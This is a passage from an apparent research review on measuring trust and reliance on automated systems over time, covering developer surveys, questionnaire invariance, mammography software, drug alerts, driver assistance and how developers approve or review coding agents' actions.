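By the summer of 2023, however, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Some of them probably had it in mind when they answered, regardless of the definition. Someone who was happy in 2022 for a formula to set insurance premiums might have objected in 2023 because they imagined a chatbot doing it, even if their opinion of the formula hadn't changed.

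Like researchers who repeat an old experiment, pollsters who repeat a survey must choose whether to update their definition of the technology. Keeping the old definition makes the answers comparable, but they concern machines that fewer and fewer people think about. With a new definition, pollsters learn what people think of current systems but lose the comparison. If a survey gives no definition, respondents update the meaning themselves, and pollsters lose the comparison without having chosen to.

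One solution is to give each definition to a random half of the sample in the same year. The difference between the halves shows how much the definition affects people's answers. Baumann and colleagues suggest a similar test. Another solution is to describe a system by what it can do, such as getting nine in ten loan decisions right, and ask people how much they would trust it. If trust in that imaginary system stays level for ten years while trust in "AI" falls, people's standards have probably stayed the same and their picture of AI has changed.

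### Developers who use AI more and trust it less

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys developers every year. In its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), it asked them how much they trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow. The five answers ranged from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with a neutral one in the middle.

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust the accuracy of the output |
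|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% |
| 2025 | 80% | 33% |
| 2026 | 83% (new question) | No comparable figure |

The 2023 trust figure comes from CFOtech UK (2024), which reported that trust rose one point the following year. Distrust then rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). The neutral group shrank from about 27% to 21%, so opinion became more divided as well as more negative.

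Two articles give different figures for the fall in developers' trust in AI between 2024 and 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports a fall from 43% to 33%, while Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports one from 40% to 29%. The second pair probably leaves out the few who "highly trust" AI, since 40% is the share who "somewhat" trusted it in 2024. The fall is about ten points in both articles, but combining 43% from the first with 29% from the second would give fourteen.

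The fall may also be partly an effect of who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, almost exactly the number who said they were using AI tools, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only users. In 2025 it seems to have asked non-users too, judging by its analyst's remarks about them in TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow*. Suppose that a fifth of those who answered in 2025 did not use AI tools and that one in ten of these non-users trusted them. Trust among users would then be

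(33 − 0.2 × 10) / 0.8 ≈ 39%

and the fall among users would be about four points instead of ten. These shares are guesses, but they are plausible ones. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025 compared with 30% of weekly users, so people who never use it probably trust it even less.

That gap between daily and weekly users may exist because using the tools builds trust, or because people who trust the tools use them more. In the Osaka experiment, frequent ChatGPT users gave all advice less weight, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because weight of advice is a different measure from stated trust.

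Trust differs even more between countries. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 22% in Germany. If India's share of the respondents rose by ten percentage points and Germany's fell by ten, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points without anyone changing their mind.

With 37,302 answers, the margin of random error on the 43% figure is only about half a percentage point. But respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). About 65,000 people took part in 2024, more than 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Developers who are content with a chatbot's answers have less reason to visit a site where people answer questions, so the survey may be losing the people who trust AI most. In 2025, 35% of developers said that some of their visits to the site followed problems with AI. If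 such developers are over-represented, measured trust could fall even if trust among developers in general held steady.

### A series that broke in 2026

Stack Overflow published the latest results on 6 October 2026. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% would trust it for important decisions. Neither figure continues the earlier series, so a reader who compared them with the 33% from 2025 could mistake the first for a recovery in trust and the second for a collapse.

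The new answers are arguably more useful than the old ones. A developer who trusts AI to write a test but not to redesign a payment system could honestly answer a general question about accuracy with either "somewhat trust" or "somewhat distrust". The new answers also bear on what Lee and See call specificity, which is how far trust depends on the particular function or situation. But because the question changed, the new results can't be compared with the earlier ones, even if the new question is better.

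The question about use changed as well. From 2023 to 2025, developers said whether they used AI tools in their development process. In 2026, they ticked the kinds of AI tools or agents they used in their role at work, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. The survey also stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession, so Our World in Data instead counted people who create code as a primary part of their job. The 83% in the table is everyone except the 17.2% who use no AI tools, a figure from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. The small rise from 80% could come entirely from these changes.

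Stack Overflow could have continued its trust series by asking a random half of respondents the old trust question. About 17,000 people answered the 2026 question about use, and half that many responses would be enough to estimate trust to within about one percentage point, not counting any bias from who chooses to take part.

Even an unchanged question about "AI tools" would have covered different products by then. In 2025, 31% of developers used agents. By 2026, two thirds used coding assistants or agents, and an agent may change many files before anyone looks at its work. If trust depends on the machine, answers to a question about AI tools in general reflect a changing mix of machines.

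Small differences in wording matter between surveys too. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, asks developers how much they trusted the quality of AI-generated code in the last three months. In DORA's *Survey Questions*, the answers range from "not at all" through "a little" and "somewhat" to "a great deal". The scale has no option for active distrust. A developer who chooses "somewhat distrust" in Stack Overflow's survey might choose "a little" in DORA's, and someone reporting the results could count that as trust.

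### Falling trust and rising use

People can reasonably use a tool more while trusting it less. Suppose each suggestion from an AI tool takes two minutes to check and saves ten minutes when it is right. The suggestions are worth checking if more than one in five is right. A developer who expects half of them to be right could reasonably use the tool all day and still say that they don't trust its accuracy.

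Experience with the tools can also lower trust without making them less useful. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers said they spent more time fixing code that was almost right. They may have expected too much at first, in which case the fall in trust brought it closer to what the tools could do. Trust may equally have fallen too far, since the tools were improving quickly. The survey did not measure the tools' accuracy, so it cannot show whether calibration got better or worse.

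People may also report low trust in a system without checking its work. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* describes a survey by Sonar in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it (adding it to the project's saved history). The 96% is less dramatic than it looks, because even someone who expects one error in a thousand lines does not "fully" trust the code. Sonar also sells code review, so it gains if companies worry about unchecked code. Still, the results resemble those of Skitka's cockpit experiment, in which students underestimated the aid but followed most of its wrong instructions.

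As Raees and Papangelis point out, a trust rating also records only an overall impression. Two people can therefore give the same rating even if one catches every error and the other catches none. Logs of which suggestions developers keep and which they change are better evidence about reliance than either survey.

### When two years' averages are comparable

Many researchers measure trust with several statements instead of one and average the answers. This gives them a way to check whether a questionnaire still measures the same thing, a property called measurement invariance. The usual model treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

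answer to a statement = τ + λ × trust + error

Trust here is the attitude that all the statements are supposed to reflect, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is how much the answer changes when trust rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose trust is zero, which is usually set at the first group's average. The error covers everything else that affects the answer.

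A researcher with data from two years tests three conditions in order, each stricter than the one before.

1. *The same factor structure.* The same statements belong together in both years. This fails if people in the first year treat trust and distrust as opposites, while people in the second can feel both at once, for instance because they trust a chatbot's grammar and suspect its facts.
2. *The same loadings.* Each statement is equally sensitive to trust in both years. Suppose "I am familiar with the system" has a loading of 0.8 for autopilots and 0.2 for chatbots, because getting to know a chatbot also means seeing its mistakes. A rise of one unit in trust would then raise the answer by 0.8 in one case and 0.2 in the other.
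3. *The same intercepts.* People with the same level of trust give the same answer to each statement in both years.

The third condition decides whether the averages are comparable. When the loadings are equal, the change in the average answer to a statement is

change in answer = (τ₂ − τ₁) + λ × (trust₂ − trust₁)

The researcher sees only the total on the left. It equals λ times the change in trust only if the intercepts are the same. Otherwise the same total could come from a change in trust, a change in how people read the statement, or both.

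Suppose a questionnaire has three statements, each averaging 5 out of 7 in the first year. One of them is "The system is deceptive", scored in reverse so that a high number means trust. Over the next few years, people learn that chatbots sometimes invent quotations. They rely on chatbots as readily as before and find them just as dependable, but their average on the deception statement drops to 4.1. That change alone lowers the average of all three statements from 5 to 4.7. If the standard deviation is 1, this looks like a fall in trust of 0.3 standard deviations, more than twice the change in Swiss acceptance.

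To run the test, the researcher fits the model to both years at once, first holding only the structure equal, then the loadings as well, then the intercepts. If the fit gets clearly worse at one of these steps, the condition fails. A common rule of thumb is that the comparative fit index, a measure of fit, should not fall by more than 0.01. When only one or two statements worsen the fit, the researcher can let those differ and compare trust using the rest.

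The invariance test detects only statements whose answers shift by more or less than the others. If people come to read "system" as a worse machine, and the answer to every statement drops in proportion to its loading, the questionnaire will pass the test and the results will show a fall in trust. Trust would indeed be lower, but it would be trust in a different machine, so a questionnaire that passes the test still needs to describe the machine clearly.

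The test also needs several statements, so it does not work on Stack Overflow's single trust question. With only one question, researchers cannot tell whether people's trust has changed or whether they now read the question differently. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) reports that single questions are still quite common in research on trust in automation.

### Questionnaires written for older machines

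One of the best-known trust questionnaires is the twelve-statement scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Five of its statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers often reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all twelve.

Several of these statements may work differently for an LLM. Few people would call an alarm deceptive for giving a false reading, but the word fits a chatbot that confidently defends a false claim much better. "The system provides security" makes sense for a collision warning, but a chatbot user may wonder whether it refers to passwords. A user may agree with "I am familiar with the system" because they know the chatbot's name and screen, even if the company has just replaced the model behind them. These are reasons to expect the intercepts to differ,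 but we would need data on both kinds of machine to know whether they do.

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting its Cronbach's α, which rises as the answers to different statements agree more closely. Razin and Feigh put the usual minimum at 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, and they warn that α also rises with the number of statements. If every pair of statements correlates at 0.3, five statements give an α of 0.68 and twelve give 0.84, although the statements in the longer questionnaire are no better. An α above about 0.95 probably means that the statements repeat each other.

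A high α in both years is not evidence of invariance either. The Swiss survey included a scale of digital skills, on which people rated how well they understood terms such as "spyware", "cache" and "phishing". Its α was 0.88 in 2022 and 0.87 in 2023, so the answers agreed with each other about equally well in both years. If everyone had learned the word "phishing" from the news between the two surveys, the average would have gone up, but α could have stayed the same.

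Razin and Feigh found that results from different groups are hard to compare because there are so many trust questionnaires and their testing is so uneven. Researchers tend to reuse the questionnaire they know or write a new one. Razin and Feigh mapped the terms in the better-tested questionnaires onto each other and combined the results. They argue that a common structure of trust is emerging from thirty years of work. Their paper dates from March 2023, so the questionnaires behind that structure mostly predate public use of LLMs. A structure that fits people's trust in robots and websites could still fail the first of the three conditions with chatbots.

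New questionnaires for AI can cover what the old ones leave out, such as autonomy and conversation. But if researchers simply switch, they lose the link with two decades of results, much as Stack Overflow did in 2026. They would do better to give the same people both questionnaires for a few years, about an older machine and an LLM. They could then use the statements that pass the invariance test to compare trust in the two, and the new statements to measure what is specific to LLMs.

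### Questions that suit several generations

Some old survey questions can be reused without rewording. In 1989, Earl Wiener reported on a survey of airline pilots that covered whether the automation in their aircraft still surprised them. Someone who supervises an AI agent could answer the same question today. It concerns an event the person remembers, so the answer depends less than a trust rating on what they take "trust" to mean. Comparing the answers would still require a common base, because a pilot who is surprised once in 50 flights and a developer who is surprised once in 50 tasks have the same rate per use, but the developer may finish 50 tasks in a week.

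In 1951, a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed abilities in which people surpassed machines, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and abilities in which machines surpassed people, such as responding quickly and doing repetitive work. More than sixty years later, de Winter and Hancock surveyed the public on the same items. Nobody had surveyed the public in 1951, so any difference between the two dates combines the progress of machines with the difference between a few experts and a large lay sample. Researchers could still use the list to start a proper series of surveys now, because its items name abilities instead of products. People's answers would show whether they had noticed that machines can do something new. The Capability-Personalization Framework requires a measure of this belief, which Qin and colleagues had to get from coders.

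## Observations of systems in everyday use

Hospitals and software companies keep records of what people do with automated systems at work. These people have real patients or real projects, and many use the same system for years. In some workplaces, a newer kind of system has replaced an older one, so researchers can compare how people respond to each. The main weakness of these records is that they rarely include whether the system was right.

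### Two generations of mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is pattern-recognition software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In the United States, its use with digital screening mammograms grew from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that US rules required radiologists to interpret the image before they saw the marks. On paper, hospitals had therefore already adopted the remedy of answering before seeing the advice. Radiologists also had to keep any finding of their own that the software had not marked.

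In an early study by Freer and Ulissey, radiologists alone found 41 of 49 cancers and computer-aided detection (CAD) found 40. CAD marked the eight cancers that the radiologists had missed, which raised the number found by 19.5%. Yet radiologists rejected 97.4% of its marks.

Rejecting 97.4% of the marks does not by itself show severe under-reliance, because most of the marks were false. If the software makes two marks per woman and 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, only 10 of its 2,000 marks are right, even if it marks every cancer twice. A radiologist who rejected 97.4% of the 2,000 marks would still accept 52, and at least 42 of those would be false alarms.

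Fenton and colleagues published a much larger study in 2007, covering 429,345 mammograms at 43 US sites, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2% at those seven sites. False alarms among healthy women therefore rose by nearly a third, from 9.8% to 12.8%. Biopsies increased by 19.7%, but the rate of cancer detection did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*. If radiologists at these sites rejected marks as often as Freer and Ulissey's did, they followed too much of the software's advice even though they rejected nearly all of it.

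Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) re-examined computer-aided detection (CAD) after it had become standard, in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Across more than 625,000 mammograms read by 271 radiologists, CAD improved no measure of accuracy (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). Radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD found a smaller share of cancers when they used it (England and Jiang, *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, 2015).

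Based on the cockpit experiments, we would expect this result if radiologists had begun to treat unmarked areas as safe. But Lehman and colleagues used existing records and did not assign CAD at random, so the patients or equipment may have differed between readings with CAD and readings without it.

Results with current AI are much better. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings for them. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings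 were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance.

All of these studies measure detection, and they reveal reliance only indirectly. For a radiologist who sees the software's marks,

share of cancers found = m × f + (1 − m) × u

Here m is the share of cancers that the software marks, f is the share of marked cancers that the radiologist acts on, and u is the share of unmarked cancers that the radiologist finds. If the software marks 90% of cancers, a radiologist who acts on 85% of the marked cancers and finds 40% of the unmarked ones detects 80.5% in total. If the software marks only 75%, a radiologist who acts on 90% of the marked cancers and finds 52% of the unmarked ones also detects 80.5%. The second radiologist is more vigilant, but the worse software brings the detection rate down to the same level.

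The Swedish trial also changed how many radiologists read each image, so we can't attribute its benefit to the way they used the marks. We also can't subtract the American results from the Swedish ones, because radiologists in the two countries evidently had very different standards for calling a woman back. Specificity was about 90% at the American sites before CAD and 98.5% in Sweden without AI.

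*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives more direct evidence of how radiologists respond to current AI. The radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI support they found 75% of the cancers, compared with 81% without it, and correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women, compared with 67%. With AI they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed without it.

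So the AI even led radiologists to dismiss findings they would otherwise have reported. This fits the 2023 laboratory experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. But both studies were exercises with far more cancers or errors than a clinic would see. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the first 80,033 women of the Swedish trial, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists who expect cancer in every second image probably read more suspiciously, and the AI may have removed some of that suspicion.

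Hiding the AI's results from radiologists would help to separate its accuracy from its influence on them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which the AI worked as a third reader and the two radiologists did not see its results. Mammograms with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out. If a clinic used the same AI both in this way and with its marks visible to radiologists, the difference in their first readings would show how much the marks influence them.

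### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. Van der Sijs and colleagues' review of the early research, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

Later figures fall in the same range. Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that prescribers overrode about 53% of alerts for outpatients, and in 2018 that they overrode about 73% for hospital patients. The settings and the mixes of alerts differed, so the higher second figure doesn't mean that prescribers had become more dismissive.

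Nanji's team also had reviewers judge whether the overrides were appropriate. They judged about 53% appropriate in the first study and 60% in the second. If the cases they reviewed were typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 25% of all alerts in the first study and 29% in the second. The override rate of 73% therefore overstates under-reliance, which is still substantial.

Doctors seem to accept alerts more often when the alerts are better. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals' alerts about drug interactions. Doctors accepted 29% of alerts at the hospital that sorted them by severity and 10% at the hospital that presented them all alike. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Lee and See's view that reliance follows what people believe about a machine's performance. It also suggests that override rates have stayed high because doctors who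 see mostly unhelpful alerts have little reason to stop overriding them.

### Drivers who get used to partial automation

Some cars can steer and keep their distance on a main road while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The driver's job is then similar to the monitoring tasks that Parasuraman and colleagues set in 1993.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers, ten of whom had a Volvo that could keep itself in its lane. With that system on, these ten were more than twice as likely after a month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The change was in the direction expected from laboratory studies, but it took weeks instead of 20 minutes.

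Newer cars try to keep the driver attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, reported in 2024 on 14 people who had a Tesla for a month. Together, they drove more than 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They learned to respond quickly, usually with a nudge of the steering wheel, before the warnings escalated.

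The reminders clearly changed what drivers did with their hands. It is much less certain that they made drivers watch the road, because the car was checking for pressure on the wheel. A camera that follows the driver's eyes is harder to fool, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. With groups of 10 and 14 people, these studies are too small to show whether the newer car's drivers were more attentive overall than the older car's.

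### Developers who let coding agents act alone

Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, unless they changed its settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

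Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so only people who let it run without approval need to interrupt.

Experience with an agent only partly explains the rise in automatic approval. People who dislike an agent stop using it, so the experienced group contains mostly satisfied users. A person's hundredth session also often uses a better model than their first.

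For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. The developers interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5% of turns and corrected it or complained about a failure after roughly 46%, so they were hardly passive. But the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the code saved to the project rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% a few months later.

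In those sessions, developers kept 65% of the lines that the agent wrote, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work may have been better or the developers less careful. The agent's code was less secure, with 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15. This suggests that the developers were less careful, although they may hand over the whole job mainly on projects where security matters little to them.

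By the summer of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most of the commands were presumably safe, so these figures do not prove carelessness, just as the radiologists' 97.4% did not prove neglect. When the agent proposed a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time. People evidently do push back when a proposal needs thought, though a rejection may only be a request for a small change.

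Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command by having a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, this decline is the closest parallel with an LLM agent to Parasuraman's finding about people who monitor a reliable machine.

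An independent study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), found a similar trend among 400 people who reviewed agents' work on the code-sharing site GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate for agents' proposed changes rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and last reviews. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

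Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who were only updating their opinion of the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. This argument is incomplete because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. Reviewers also took longer to respond, with a median of 13.5 hours rather than 3.9, but that time is measured from when the agent submitted the change and probably reflects a longer queue.

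### Software updates as natural experiments

When a company replaces a model overnight, its users stay nearly the same. Researchers can treat the update as a natural experiment, meaning a change to one thing, at a known time, that they did not arrange. If acceptance jumps on the day of the update, the new model is the likely cause, while a gradual rise over months that doesn't follow the updates more likely comes from changes in users' habits or in who the users are.

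Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top one in 1,000) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. But people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce gradual growth. The number of users then doubled by mid-February, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. A change in who uses a system can evidently hide a change in trust or be mistaken for one.

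Even a clean jump in acceptance has two quite different explanations. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong,

acceptance rate = (1 − e) × (share of right outputs accepted) + e × (share of wrong outputs accepted)

The figures below are invented. In one case, the update halves the errors and people check as much as before. In the other, the update doesn't improve accuracy but people check less, perhaps because of the publicity.

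| | Wrong outputs | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Overall acceptance | Errors caught per 100 outputs | Errors accepted per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20% | 95% | 50% | 86% | 10 | 10 |
| After: fewer errors | 10% | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 5 | 5 |
| After: less checking | 20% | 95% | 72.5% | 90.5% | 5.5 | 14.5 |

In both cases, acceptance rises by 4.5 points and users catch about half as many errors. The rise is justified in the first case, where accepted errors also halve. In the second, accepted errors increase by almost half, which would not be visible in the record of approvals.

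Rollbacks, in which developers undo a change they had accepted, can help tell the cases apart. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to read approval rates together with rollbacks. If both are rising, the higher approval rate does not justify giving the agent more freedom. In the invented example, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 11.6% to 5.5% when the model improves and rises to 16% when people check less. Rollbacks should fall and rise with it, though they include only the errors that somebody eventually notices.

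Employers can also test the people who use a system directly. For agents that need human approval, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they can do harm. An employer who did this before and after each update could estimate the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

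The clearest natural experiment so far began on 12 June 2026, when a US export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, three days after releasing it. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers through the change and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The comparison controls for anything that affected everyone on the same day, such as a holiday.

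Hua measured how often developers merged a proposed change into the project within seven days. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% range from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also compared the same developers in the week before and the week after five ordinary upgrades. The rate was 0.9 points lower after the upgrades, with a range from 1.9 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

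Hua was studying productivity, but merging an agent's code is also a way of relying on the agent, and how often developers did so hardly changed with the model. Developers may accept nearly everything, whichever model wrote it. Hua's explanation is that they mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do, in which case there was no reason for acceptance to change. Automated tests on the code failed about as often after the upgrades as before, which supports this explanation.

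The merge rate also had little room to rise, because developers who upgraded were already merging 94.5% of their changes. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers merging their own work accounted for 95% of the merges, and 90% of the changes had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the work finished, but doesn't establish that it was correct.

Studying a short window around an update helps because people's work has little time to change. Hua found no sign that developers gave the new models harder tasks in the first week, though they probably would have over a longer period. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, and the estimated market value of the average session's work rose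 by 27%. Even if the acceptance rate had stayed steady over those months, reliance could have risen considerably, because people would have been accepting more valuable work just as readily.

Updates can change the software around a model as well as the model itself. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that developers accepted suggestions less often in newer versions of their code editor. The researchers' industry partner thought that a model trained on older data suited the newer versions less well, which would mean that the assistant had become worse although its model had not changed.

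A new default setting can have a much larger effect. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans started in a mode that replaces most requests for approval with an automated check. The share of sessions without manual approval must have jumped that month, whether or not anyone trusted the agent more. A researcher who didn't know about the setting could easily mistake the jump for an increase in trust.

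### Finding out whether the accepted output was right

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, notes that acceptance depends on both how well the output matches what the user wanted and the user's threshold for approving it. A log records only their combined result, and the entry is the same whether a developer read every line and agreed or pressed the key without looking. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not see whether people went on to use the code from its sessions. Even code that stays in a project for years may contain an undiscovered error.

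Medical researchers can partly solve this problem by waiting for outcomes. Gommers and colleagues estimated what each screening method had missed by counting the cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. Nanji's reviewers judged each override by looking back at the patient's circumstances. Software companies could do something similar by having experts examine a random sample of accepted outputs without knowing which model had produced them.

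Such a check does not need to be very large. In the invented example, the share of accepted outputs that were wrong fell from 11.6% to 5.5% when the model improved. Experts would need to examine about 330 accepted outputs from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. They would also have to examine some of the rejected outputs, because any good work that users have stopped accepting would be found only there.
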